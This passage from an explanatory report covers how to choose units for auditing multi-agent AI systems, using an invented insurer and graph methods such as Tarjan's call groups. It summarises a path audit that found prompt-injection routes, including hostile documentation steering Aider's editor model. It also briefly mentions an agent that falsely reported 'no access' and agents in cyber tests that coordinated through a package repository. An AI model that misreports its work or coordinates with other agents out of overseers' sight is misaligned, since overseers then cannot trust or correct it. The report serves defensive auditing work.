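Small units also make faults easier to locate, and researchers are trying to automate the search for faults in larger ones. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reviews several methods. The Who&When dataset contains failure logs in which annotators marked the responsible agent and step. AgenTracer is a model trained partly on runs with planted faults and partly on replays in which researchers changed a step to see whether the outcome changed.

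These methods cannot yet replace a small, controlled test. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that in its tests of multi-agent systems, faulty runs often finished without any error signal. Language models that judge the same failure can also disagree about its cause. An auditor who tests Reader alone and finds a wrong amount knows that the error came from Reader or its input, while one who starts from a wrong payment has to rule out several other agents first.

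Tests of a single agent also take less effort to repeat. Reader can process the same 200 forms every time its model changes, and any difference in the results is fairly easy to interpret. In a test of all eight agents, a small change in Triage's wording may send a claim down another route, so the second run no longer tests the same thing.

PwC's *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025) recommends giving each agent its own identifier, version and validation history, and giving the assembled system a separate set. A company could then reuse a validated agent in several systems without starting again, as long as it checks that the earlier assumptions still hold in each new setting. Reuse is the argument most likely to appeal to whoever is paying, because the potential saving is large. PwC notes that banks and similar firms typically take one to three months to validate a single risk model,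 though it doesn't claim that agents need as long. The arrangement is sensible, but PwC sells risk services and its article is an opinion piece without test results.

Many multi-agent failures also begin with one agent's error. For example, a test of the agent that falsely reported "no access" could have found the error before other agents relied on it. Reid and colleagues treat single-agent failures as the baseline that any organisation must deal with, but warn that researchers still struggle to characterise them. Auditing the agents individually first is therefore worthwhile, even if the final conclusion concerns a group.

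### What a path audit found

Security testing gives a fairly direct comparison between methods that use paths and methods that don't. AgentLens (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AGENTLENS*) audits paths inside an agent application. It draws a graph of the application's components, marks possible weaknesses and existing safeguards, and looks for paths from where outside text can enter to an operation that could do damage. It then runs the application to check whether each path leads to a security violation.

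If the auditor can't afford to test every path, AgentLens ranks them by

$$\text{Priority}(p) = 0.7\,\hat V(p) - 0.3\,\hat L(p)$$

where $\hat V(p)$ is the combined severity of the weaknesses on path $p$ and $\hat L(p)$ is its length, each divided by the largest value among the paths. A short path through serious weaknesses therefore comes first. Lv and colleagues chose the two weights by trial, and in their own experiments they tested every path.

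They applied the tool to five open-source coding applications: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It produced 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per application on average. On Langflow, a tool for building agents, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities. AgentFuzz, which tests weaknesses that a single prompt can trigger, found three. Agent Audit, the same code scanner that Nian and colleagues used, found none that the researchers could confirm. On Aider, AgentLens found eight, AgentFuzz found none and Agent Audit found three.

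One of the vulnerabilities is at a handoff. In one of Aider's modes, an "architect" model plans a code change and an "editor" model carries it out. Hostile instructions in a project's documentation could influence what the editor received. Testing the editor alone, with well-formed plans as input, would probably have missed this.

Counting the weak points in each component would also have been a poor measure of the danger. Goose had 303 weak points but only 12 paths, while Aider had 60 weak points and 19 paths. The paths didn't always combine several weak points, though. MetaGPT's paths contained one each on average, so they were useful for showing that an attacker could reach it.

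The comparison between tools doesn't isolate the effect of the unit, because AgentLens also differs in other ways, such as using multi-turn conversations. A test on Aider provides better evidence. Lv and colleagues removed the graph and its paths but kept the list of weaknesses, and this reduced version found fewer vulnerabilities than the full one.

A path audit of this kind needs the application's source code, prompts, permission settings and safeguards, as well as a safe copy of the application to run. It can also miss vulnerabilities. On a separate set of 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, AgentLens found 15, while its underlying language model alone found at most two. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in the five coding applications. The method also would not reveal a slow drift in the insurer's Thresholds note, because the paths stay inside one application and concern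 security.

### What eight files showed together

An audit can also use documents as its unit. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, audited the written instructions of AEGIS, a production system that manages software tickets. This system is different from the Aegis tool that inspects tool calls and signs records. AEGIS has seven agents, each with its own instruction file, and an eighth file sets common rules for all of them. The eight files total 7,152 lines.

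Claude models checked the files in nine rounds over about five weeks and found 51 defects, which Calboreanu fixed between rounds. At first the models read one file at a time. Later they compared a few files, and from the sixth round they read all eight together.

| Rounds | Files read together | Defects found | Mismatched data formats between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| 3–5 | 1 to 3 | 22 | 2 |
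| 6–9 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | | 51 | 5 |

The last column lists the defects that no single-file review could detect. In one, an agent wrote a field called `priority_score`, but the next agent expected `fix_priority`. Each file was consistent on its own, but when the system ran, the second agent might have sorted an empty list without reporting an error.

Only 14 of the 51 defects (27%) involved more than one file, so an auditor who read each file separately could have found most of them. But that auditor could have missed all five format mismatches, which were the only defects that Calboreanu rated as highly severe.

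Choosing the right unit was necessary but not enough. The models read all eight files together in rounds 6 and 7 but didn't find the `priority_score` mismatch until round 8.

AEGIS is one case, and its audit was not independent. Calboreanu works for the company that holds the commercial rights to products built on AEGIS, classified the defects himself, and used Claude models to check instructions that Claude models had written. He changed the method during the audit. He never tried a single pass over all eight files at the start, so he can't separate the benefit of reading files together from the benefit of looking nine times. He also didn't test whether fixing the defects made the agents work better.

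Calboreanu also ran a smaller check in which models from four companies read four invented files totaling 114 lines. The files contained five planted defects, two of which involved more than one file. The OpenAI and Google models found all five in each of three attempts. This makes it less likely that only Claude can do this kind of audit, but auditing 114 lines is much easier than auditing 7,152.

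### When every stage passes and the path fails

A separate invented example shows the same problem with numbers. A recruitment company uses three agents, one after another, to screen job applicants. Its policy is that for any two groups of applicants, the lower pass rate must be at least 0.80 times the higher one. An auditor checks each agent against this rule with 10,000 applicants from group A and 10,000 from group B.

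| Stage | Group A pass rate | Group B pass rate | Ratio | Group A remaining | Group B remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 80% | 68% | 0.85 | 8,000 | 6,800 |
| Second agent | 50% | 42.5% | 0.85 | 4,000 | 2,890 |
| Third agent | 50% | 42.5% | 0.85 | 2,000 | about 1,228 |

Every agent clears the threshold. Over the whole path, though, 20% of group A get through and only 12.3% of group B, and the ratio is

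$$0.85 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 = 0.85^3 \approx 0.61.$$

Each of the three stages passes on its own, but together they clearly fail. Auditing the handoffs wouldn't help, because each agent sends on exactly the people it selected. To guarantee an overall ratio of at least 0.80 with the same minimum at each stage, the company would have to set that minimum at $0.80^{1/3}$, or about 0.93.

This failure can arise without any unexpected interaction between the agents, because the ratios from the three stages multiply. An auditor with the three stage reports could calculate it without running anything, as long as each pass rate covers the applicants who actually reached that stage. If each agent was audited on a separate test set, multiplying the ratios could give the wrong answer, because the people who reach the third agent are not a random sample of those who applied. The company needs a conclusion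 about the whole path, even if most of the evidence comes from single agents.

### A procedure for choosing

Auditors should start from a possible harm when choosing the unit to audit. If they start from a diagram of the system, they will tend to pick whatever is easiest to outline on it.

1. Name the harm precisely enough to recognise it. "Bad decisions" is too vague. "The insurer rejects a growing share of valid claims" is something an auditor can look for.
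2. Find the agents that can contribute to it, by following the influence arrows backward from the harm and checking for shared models.
3. Take the smallest unit that contains those agents and the stores through which they affect one another.
4. Add checks at the unit's edges, where work or information enters and leaves.

The second step needs judgement. At the invented insurer, the influence arrows lead from every agent to every other, so applying the step literally would always select the whole deployment. An agent should be included if a plausible change in its output could cause or noticeably worsen the harm. For the growing share of rejections, the unit should include the loop of Assessor, Thresholds and Triage. Messages can be left out because it only reports the result.

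Fraud is a harder case, because its warnings may lead Assessor to reject a claim. The auditor could include Fraud, or leave it out on the assumption that its warnings haven't become more frequent. The audit report should state that assumption, which an experiment can later test.

If Fraud stays out, the unit's three neighbours are Intake, Fraud and Payments. Calls between the unit and these neighbours number 2,500 a week, almost half of the 5,200 total, so the auditor would check a sample. Comparing what Intake passes on with the original claim forms would show whether Triage is working from correct details. Counting Fraud's warnings each week would test the assumption behind leaving it out. If the count doubles, Fraud should join the unit. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that the results of these checks have to reach someone who can act on them.

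Other harms at the same insurer lead to other units:

| Harm | Smallest useful unit | Check at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts misread from clear claim forms | Reader | Whether Intake receives the amounts that Reader extracted |
| Payments that differ from the approved amount | The handoff from Assessor to Payments | Approved amounts against bank records |
| Claims that take too long although every agent meets its own time limit | The path from Intake to Messages | Arrival of the claim and delivery of the letter |
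| A growing share of valid claims rejected | Triage, Assessor and Thresholds | Intake's details and Fraud's warnings |

One deployment can therefore need several audits, which can share some evidence. For example, the tests of Reader also support the edge check on Intake's details if they cover the same version of Reader and the same kinds of form.

The procedure only covers harms someone has thought of. Before July 2026, few auditors would have listed "agents organise an attack through a package repository" and traced the arrows backward from it. An auditor should therefore keep some of the budget for a broad, shallow look at the whole deployment, such as searching the shared stores for messages that don't fit any workflow.

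## Whether agents that call one another form the right unit

Choosing a unit by starting from a harm takes judgement, and two auditors may draw different boundaries around the same agents. Grouping agents by their calls takes almost no judgement, because an algorithm can do it from the call table alone. The resulting groups take little computation to find and have some convenient mathematical properties, but it is less certain that they make good audit units.

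### Finding the call groups

A call group is a set of agents that can all reach one another by following calls, and to which no other agent can be added. At the invented insurer, Triage and Assessor call each other, and so do Assessor and Fraud, so these three agents form a call group. Intake can reach all three, but no agent calls Intake, so it is a group of one. Payments is also a group of one, because it calls only Messages, which calls no other agent. No agent can belong to two groups, because the members of both could then reach one another through it and would form a single group.

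Groups of agents that call one another are easy to spot on a diagram of eight agents, but finding them among 800 takes an algorithm, usually the one that the computer scientist Robert Tarjan published in 1972. It follows calls as far as they lead before backing up, and keeps an open list of agents that it has reached but not yet placed in a group. It gives each agent a visit number, which records the order of arrival, and a low number, which records the earliest agent on the open list that the algorithm has found a way back to from that agent.

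1. On reaching an agent, give it the next visit number, set its low number to the same value and add it to the open list.
2. Follow each of its calls. If the receiver is new, visit it and everything it leads to, then copy its low number to the caller if that is smaller than the caller's own. If the receiver is already on the open list, do the same with its visit number. Ignore receivers that already have a group.
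3. When an agent has no calls left to follow, compare its two numbers. If they match, that agent and everything after it on the open list form a group and leave the list. If the low number is smaller, there is a way back to an earlier agent, so the agent stays on the list.
4. If any agent is still unvisited, start again from there.

This is the result for the invented insurer, starting at Intake and taking the calls in the order of the call table:

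| What happens | Open list afterwards | Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Visit Intake (1) | Intake | |
| Visit Reader (2), which calls nobody | Intake | Reader |
| Visit Triage (3), Assessor (4) and Fraud (5) | Intake, Triage, Assessor, Fraud | |
| Fraud calls Assessor, so Fraud's low number falls to 4 | No change | |
| Assessor calls Triage, so Assessor's low number falls to 3 | No change | |
| Visit Payments (6) and Messages (7), which don't lead back | No change | Messages, then Payments |
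| Return to Triage, whose numbers are both 3 | Intake | Triage, Assessor and Fraud |
| Return to Intake, whose numbers are both 1 | Empty | Intake |
| Visit Thresholds (8), which calls nobody | Empty | Thresholds |

The algorithm visits each agent once and follows each caller-receiver pair once, so even a large deployment takes very little computing time.

The three agents make 1,800 calls to one another each week. Another 1,700 calls cross the group's edge, with 1,000 arriving from Intake and 700 going to Payments. So 51% of the calls involving the group are internal, and the rest, almost half, need checks at the edge. The percentage doesn't affect which agents belong to the group, since a single call in each direction would be enough to join two agents.

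### Removing the loops

If the auditor draws each group as one point and keeps only the arrows between groups, the new graph has no loops. This is because if a loop ran through two groups, every agent in one could reach every agent in the other and get back, so the two would already be a single group. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) uses the standard name for this graph, the condensation.

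For the invented insurer, the condensation is:

```
Intake ----> [Triage, Assessor, Fraud] ----> Payments ----> Messages
  |
  v
Reader                                       Thresholds
```

An auditor can work through this graph from upstream to downstream. After checking what Intake sends, the auditor can use a sample of it to test the group, and then use a sample of the group's approvals to test Payments. If Payments produces a wrong amount, the auditor already knows whether its input was sound. Tarjan's algorithm finds each group only after all the groups it calls, so reversing its results lists callers first, which is the order the auditor needs.

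Intake comes before Reader in this order, but it also uses Reader's answers, so an auditor should examine Reader before trusting what Intake passes on. *SpecForge* (2026), a system that describes what pieces of code do, handles this by working in the opposite direction, describing a function only after all the functions it calls. When functions call one another in a loop, the system treats them as one unit and rewrites all their descriptions together to keep them consistent.

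The closest use with AI agents is in *ChatDev 2.0* (Yao, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform for building multi-agent systems. The platform uses Tarjan's algorithm to decide the order in which agents run. When its scheduler reaches a group of agents that call one another, it holds back any output that returns to the agent where work entered the group, and delivers that output in the next round. If a smaller loop remains, the scheduler applies the same rule again, and a limit on the number of rounds guarantees that the run ends. At the invented insurer, the scheduler would hold back Assessor's calls to Triage and then Fraud's calls to Assessor, so the agents would run in the order Triage, Assessor, Fraud.

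An auditor could borrow this method to examine a group one round at a time, though Yao and colleagues did not try it for auditing. They rebuilt three existing multi-agent systems on their platform and got broadly similar results, so the technique works for running agents.

### Why a loop spoils a fixed test

Auditing a call group as a whole makes sense because, inside a loop, an agent's inputs depend on its own earlier outputs. A fixed set of test inputs therefore cannot represent its work.

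Take Triage at the invented insurer, which receives 1,000 new claims a week from Intake and 100 returned claims from Assessor. Suppose that it misroutes 2% of new claims and 30% of returned ones, which are harder. Its overall error rate is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.02 + 100 \times 0.30}{1{,}100} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The insurer then installs a new version of Triage that is just as accurate on both kinds of claim but explains its choices less clearly, so Assessor sends 300 claims back instead of 100. The error rate rises to

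$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.02 + 300 \times 0.30}{1{,}300} \approx 8.5\%.$$

A test on a fixed set of new claims gives 2% both times. Adding last month's returned claims to the test doesn't solve the problem. The old version of Triage caused those returns, so an auditor can't tell from them how many claims, or what kinds, the new version will get back.

Testing the three agents together solves this problem, at least for calls. The auditor feeds in 1,000 recorded claims from Intake and lets the agents call one another as usual. Nothing the group does can change what Intake sends, because Intake would be part of the group if the group could reach it. A smaller set would not work. If the auditor tested only Triage and Assessor, Fraud would still be outside, sending back work that depends on what Assessor sent it. A call group is therefore the smallest set that contains a given agent and whose incoming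 calls don't depend on the set's own behaviour.

This argument matters most for tests meant to predict future behaviour. An auditor who wants to know whether the insurer broke a payment rule last March can check the records and needs no test inputs. The argument also has less force when few cases go round the loop. If Assessor returned one claim a year, a fixed test of Triage would be good enough.

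The nearest experimental evidence is *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), in which two teams of agents wrote reports on the same 43 laptops. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, with the same models in the same roles. In one team, the manager could send work back at most twice per report, and in the other it could only comment. First drafts from the team whose manager could send work back were statistically indistinguishable from the other team's reports on every measure of the text. Its finished reports, however, used 53% more hedging words such as "may" and scored lower for clarity and usefulness, so a test of only the writer's first drafts would have missed the difference.

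The result fits the argument but is only weak evidence for it. The gap in usefulness was about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and the judges were language models. The manager that could return work also read everything the team had written, while the other manager read only the latest contribution, so the loop was not quite the only difference between the two teams. Agachan and colleagues also measured the quality of reports rather than safety.

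### What other auditors use as the unit

Nobody appears to have proposed or tested call groups as audit units. Searches of research papers and the wider web found no such proposal, and no standard that adopts one, though the full text of a standard from a body such as ISO or NIST could contain something similar. The algorithm and the loop-free graph are established mathematics, but their relevance to auditing is an inference.

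Published methods mostly use units other than groups of agents that call one another. Lv and colleagues follow paths through a graph, as do Li and colleagues. *BRA-Audit* (2026) describes a method that inspects selected outputs while the agents run, together with the relevant context since the last inspection. PwC recommends validating each agent and then the assembled system, with no intermediate groups.

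An auditor may not need a graph. *EAIR* (2026) reports an experiment in which an auditing agent examined the same 100 recorded runs with an annotated graph of the interactions, with a bare graph and with no graph. A language model that wasn't told which version the auditor had used graded the findings, and judged that the auditor had recovered the planted risks in all three conditions. The auditor made only one attempt per run in each condition. It was also always given the right records, so the experiment didn't test how to choose a unit. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a clever way of drawing the graph will make much difference once the auditor has good records.

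### Grouping by call density

Another way to group agents is to look for sets that call one another more than their overall activity would lead one to expect. Network researchers call this community detection. A common method, Louvain, starts with every agent alone and moves each one to whichever neighbouring group improves a score called modularity the most. When no move helps, it merges each group into one point and repeats, as *LLM-Enhanced Dynamic Financial Knowledge Graphs for Cross-Entity Signal Propagation and alpha discovery* (2026) explains in an appendix. The score, in its usual form, is

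$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{D_c}{2m}\right)^2 \right]$$

where $m$ is the total number of calls, $L_c$ the number inside group $c$, and $D_c$ the calls that its members make plus those that they receive. The squared term is roughly the share of calls that would fall inside the group by chance. The direction of calls doesn't count.

For the invented insurer, the best split puts Intake, Reader and Triage in one group, and Assessor, Fraud, Payments and Messages in the other:

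$$Q = \frac{2{,}000 + 2{,}200}{5{,}200} - \left(\frac{5{,}000}{10{,}400}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{5{,}400}{10{,}400}\right)^2 \approx 0.31.$$

This splits the call group, separating Triage from Assessor even though they send work back and forth. A grouping that keeps the call group whole, with Intake and Reader in a second group and Payments and Messages in a third, scores 0.29. The two scores are so close that a small change in traffic could reverse their order.

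Both groupings are valid, because they serve different purposes. Density shows where most of the traffic is, which helps an insurer divide work among audit teams so that few calls cross between them. It can't show whether an agent's output comes back to that agent. The 1,000 weekly calls between Intake and Reader, for example, all go in one direction, so they form no loop.

*TerraLingua* (2026) uses density-based groups as units of analysis, though in a simulated world rather than a deployment. The researchers detected communities of agents and analysed each community's combined logs. Because they added up interactions over the whole simulation, a community could include agents that had never existed at the same time. An auditor who wants to know what a group did jointly would have to rule that out.

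### Objection: files also connect agents

At the invented insurer, Thresholds, Assessor and Triage are in a loop that runs through the claims store and the note. The algorithm misses this loop because it follows only calls between agents.

The remedy is to add the arrows through stores before running the algorithm. The group then has four members: Triage, Assessor, Fraud and Thresholds.

*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) proposes a similar rule for test runs. Evaluators should count two runs separately only if they have blocked each relevant route between them or shown that it makes no difference. Otherwise, they should model the connection or treat the runs as one larger unit. To demonstrate the problem, Casheekar and Tangirala replayed fixed tool calls in pairs of runs, with no language model involved. When both runs used the same stored value, the earlier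 run changed the later one's result in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when each run had its own copy or when the researchers reset and checked the value. They had built delays and the shared value into the experiment, so 150 out of 200 is not an estimate of how often real runs interfere.

Their rule also gives an auditor an alternative to enlarging the group. The insurer could freeze the Thresholds note during a test and confirm that it didn't change. The auditor could then test Triage, Assessor and Fraud on their own, although the result would hold only for that version of the note.

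The remedy doesn't work when every agent uses the same store. If all eight agents can read and write the claims store, all eight join the group, and the algorithm doesn't narrow down what to audit. The audit map's distinction between possible and observed routes helps, because an auditor can compute one group from each.

### Objection: most calls return an answer

If the answer that Reader returns to Intake counts as an arrow, Reader and Intake can reach each other. The same is true of every other call, so all seven calling agents at the invented insurer form one group.

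The direction of links can greatly affect how many agents count as connected. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) reports that 99.9% of the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were connected when direction was ignored. The largest group in which every agent could reach every other by following the links contained only 33.5% of the agents.

The argument about fixed tests justifies leaving out a returned answer when it can't affect the later input of the agent that gave it. Keeping the group small would not be reason enough alone. Reader's answer goes to Intake and then to Triage, but Reader's next input is a new customer's claim form, which doesn't depend on that answer. A fixed set of claim forms is therefore a fair test of Reader, and the returned answer doesn't have to be counted as forming a loop.

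This would change if Intake sent a form back to Reader whenever the answer looked wrong, or remembered one claim while handling the next. An auditor should therefore add a return arrow only where the answer can lead to more work for the agent that gave it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scanner that searches agents' code for such feedback, and auditors can use its list of explicit loops, functions that call themselves, agents that start again, and retries after an error. At the insurer, the auditor should check in particular whether Payments can refuse a payment and Assessor responds by trying again. If so, Payments belongs in the group.

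This narrower rule is an untested proposal. It also makes call groups somewhat less appealing, because an auditor can no longer identify them from the call table alone and must also know how each agent uses the answers it receives.

### Objection: rare calls decide the result

An auditor may want to ignore rare calls, because a single stray call could join two groups of 50 agents. But which agents end up in the invented insurer's group depends heavily on the cutoff. With 5,200 calls a week, a 2% cutoff is 104 calls and a 5% cutoff is 260.

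| Links that the auditor keeps | What drops out | Call group that remains |
|---|---|---|
| All | Nothing | Triage, Assessor and Fraud |
| At least 2% of all calls | Assessor to Triage (100 calls) | Assessor and Fraud |
| At least 5% of all calls | Fraud to Assessor (200 calls) as well | None |

The loops disappear first because the links that close them tend to carry the fewest calls. Most cases in a workflow move forward, and only the exceptions go back. These return links may also carry the most important cases. The 100 returned claims make up under 2% of all calls but 9% of Triage's input, and they are probably the hardest claims it handles.

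Density-based groups also depend on what the analyst leaves out. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports five communities among the 100 most connected agents on Moltbook, after removing the weaker half of their links. It reports 99 communities among 804 agents when the general forum is left out. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two analyses cover different sets of agents, but an auditor could have presented either result as the structure of the network.

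Auditors do better to compute the groups at several limits and report all of them. The choice of limit doesn't matter if the groups stay the same. If they change, the links responsible go on a short list for closer study. The insurer has two such links, and an auditor can read a sample of their 300 calls or block each link in a trial to see what happens. A percentage of all calls is a poor limit because adding a busy but unrelated agent would push other links below it.

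### Objection: harm needs no loop

If Payments reads Assessor's $900 as $9,000, auditing the call group would miss the error, because it happens on a one-way link between an agent in the group and one outside it.

Research on spreading errors shows both what loops add and what they don't. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false claim in groups of agents and measured how many adopted it. They also derived a condition for when a small error starts to grow:

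$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance that an agent picks up the error from a neighbour in one round, and $\delta$ is the rate at which agents drop it. $A$ is the table of which agents feed information to which others, and its spectral radius $\rho(A)$ measures how fast the number of routes multiplies as routes get longer.

In a graph without loops, every route comes to an end, so $\rho(A)$ is zero and the condition can never hold. In a graph with loops, $\rho(A)$ equals the largest value found in any one of its strongly connected components. For the insurer's calls it is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and all of it comes from Triage, Assessor and Fraud. Xie and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula and gives some support to call groups. In their model, only a loop lets an error keep feeding on itself. (An analyst who counts every returned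 answer as a flow of information would get a larger value, from a larger group.)

An error can still do plenty of damage without a feedback loop. In a chain of agents, the false claim eventually reached 92% of them on average, compared with 98% in a mesh where agents communicated freely. The 92% counts fully against using call groups as the audit unit only if the chain ran strictly one way. The fitted model still implies that a one-way chain would be dangerous, because it gives each agent a 92% chance per round of picking up the error from the one before it and almost no chance of dropping it.

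Some combinations of agents fail even though no agent makes an error. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) builds on a proof by Spera that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents that are each unable to reach a forbidden state may be able to reach it together. For example, one agent may be able to read customers' medical records but not send anything outside the company, while another can send email but not read the records. The records can then leak through a single handoff from the first agent to the second.

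*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes a related problem with probabilities. Four specialist agents each give a well-calibrated answer to their own question, but the answers contradict one another when another agent combines them. Suppose a fire has four possible causes, exactly one of which is right, and the specialists give them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 120%. The paper measures the contradiction by the distance to the nearest consistent set of answers. Here that set is 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%, and the distance is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.05^2} = 0.1$. An auditor can calculate this distance from the combined answer alone, so it is enough to check for the contradiction where the answers are combined.

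This objection holds against audits that cover only call groups, but the loop-free graph also makes paths easier to audit. With loops, a claim could take an unlimited number of routes through the insurer. Treating the group as a single point leaves two routes, one from Intake to Reader and the other from Intake through the group and Payments to Messages. The auditor can test the group as a unit and then check each handoff along the longer route, including the one where $900 became $9,000.

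### Objection: agents can fail together without any link

The Reader and Fraud agents share a base model, so both can get the same invoice wrong even though neither calls the other. Grouping agents by calls puts Fraud in the group but leaves Reader out.

People often support this worry with a finding that two models give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, but this figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. The 60% is an average across pairs of models, compared with 33% by chance. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly more answer options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

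Both figures leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so neither gives the probability that they fail together. If each model errs on 10% of questions, both might be wrong on 1% of them (if their errors are independent) or on 10% (if their errors always coincide). If they agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, they would share a wrong answer on 0.6% of all questions in the first case and 6% in the second, and an auditor would plan very differently for each.

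Kim and colleagues compared different models, whereas Reader and Fraud use the same one, so their errors could overlap more. But the two agents do different jobs with different instructions, and reading an invoice is different from answering a multiple-choice question. The finding makes a shared failure plausible, although we can't use it to estimate how large that failure would be.

It also suggests that switching Fraud to another company's model may help less than hoped. Being from the same company raised models' agreement by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, and more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across companies. Similarly, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with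 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

No grouping by links will reveal this kind of failure, so the auditor has to start from the separate list of shared models. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) lists other components that two systems can share: the data used to adapt the model, the tools, the safety filters and the hosting. For each shared item, the auditor can give the agents that share it the same difficult cases and count how often they fail together. Suppose that Reader misreads 40 of 1,000 test invoices and Fraud overlooks a problem in 50. If their errors were independent, both would fail on about two invoices. If the auditor finds 25 joint failures, Fraud is a much weaker check on Reader than it appears.

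### When to use a call group

A call group is enough when the harm arises among the agents in the loop and calls are the only important route of influence. Suppose the invented insurer wants to know why some claims circulate between Triage, Assessor and Fraud for days. The three agents' records contain every step, and testing the agents together on recorded claims from Intake would show whether a proposed change shortens the delay. The auditor should still confirm that the Thresholds note isn't causing the returns, and that the agents weren't grouped because of a few stray calls.

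More often, the call group is a starting point for choosing the unit. For the rising share of rejected claims, the calls and files together give a group of Triage, Assessor, Fraud and Thresholds, but the auditor may still have grounds to leave Fraud out. The algorithm identifies which agents the auditor needs a good reason to test separately. Running it takes almost no effort once the call records exist, so it is worth doing at the start of almost any audit.

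An auditor who groups agents by which ones call one another may wrongly assume that ungrouped agents are independent. The agents in OpenAI's cyber tests coordinated through a package repository, so grouping them by their calls would have left nearly all of them ungrouped. Grouping by calls also fails to narrow the audit when every agent can call every other, because the group is then the whole system.

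## Checking the boundary by experiment

Grouping agents by their call counts doesn't show whether agents outside a group depend on what happens inside it. At the hypothetical insurer, Assessor calls Payments 700 times a week, and that number would be the same whether Payments copied every amount it received or checked each one against the invoice.

An auditor can test a proposed boundary by putting a known error into one agent's output, holding everything else fixed, and comparing the results with those of runs without the error. If results change outside the proposed unit as well as inside it, the boundary is in the wrong place for that harm.

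Records of past runs are weaker evidence than experiments. Suppose wrong payments often follow a warning from Fraud. The warnings may cause the errors, or blurred invoices may cause both. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that labelling a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it.

### Injecting a fault

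*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records a multi-agent system's runs and injects faults into them. The user runs a task normally, then runs it again with a fault at a chosen point, such as a message between two agents. Both records have the same structure, so the user can compare them step by step.

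The experiment used 30 programming tasks, run five times per condition, with a single one-second delay in the planning phase. In a two-agent demonstration, delaying a message added an average of 1.3 seconds to the run. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, delaying a message added an average of 59 seconds, and delaying one model call added 48. The median increases in ChatDev were only 6.6 and 13.9 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. Runs of the same task can also differ, and the results have no confidence intervals, so part of the slowdown may be ordinary variation.

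The tool can also drop or shorten messages, but these tests used only delays. They provide no evidence on how far a wrong statement spreads or how often later agents correct it.

Chaos engineering, which Netflix pioneered for its servers, means deliberately causing failures to see how a system copes. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) describes a doctoral project to adapt the practice to multi-agent systems and, with the firm Deloitte, bring it into system audits. The project runs until December 2028, and the paper reports a literature review but no experiments. *MA-Mesh* (2026) describes tests of this kind that shut agents down mid-task, alter their prompts and corrupt their messages, choosing the faults independently for each agent. This is a reasonable way to test resilience but a poor way to check a boundary,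 because if several agents fail at once, the auditor can't tell which fault crossed it.

### What one message can change

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest measurement of influence, in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They gave a receiving agent a question and the evidence needed to answer it, and changed only the message from another agent. The receiver saw no message, the original message, or a version with the opposite conclusion.

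Across five benchmarks and five receiving models, the receiver could answer correctly on its own in 2,667 cases. After receiving one message, it got 297 of them wrong (11.1%), and the rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and benchmark. Counting calls would have given every case the same weight, because each involved exactly one message. Gong and colleagues checked 82 of the switches to a wrong answer and found that the receiver had adopted the sender's specific error in 77.

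On a database benchmark, one model abandoned 17 correct answers after reading the message, but only 2 when it got an extra attempt without a message, so a second look at the question does not by itself explain the lost answers. Telling receivers to prioritize their own evidence didn't help.

But cutting the link would often reduce accuracy. Removing the sender's message lowered it by 21 to 25 points when the sender was right. The main sender, GPT-4o mini, is also an old and fairly weak model. More accurate senders caused fewer of these reversals, but still caused some.

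### How far errors spread

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed 346 wrong figures through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. They introduced the errors just after the first agent, a researcher, had extracted the figures from company filings. The table gives the share of wrong figures still present after each agent.

| After this agent | No checks | A check at every handoff |
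|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% |

(The first row falls short of 100% because the measurement missed a few figures written in different units.)

Without checks, the later agents corrected 26.6% of the errors. The remaining eighth or so presumably dropped out of the text uncorrected. Checks at the handoffs raised the correction rate to 54.0%, but they relied on reference figures that a live deployment usually lacks. The design partly explains the low rate without checks, since each agent saw only its predecessor's text and the reviewer had no source documents to compare it with.

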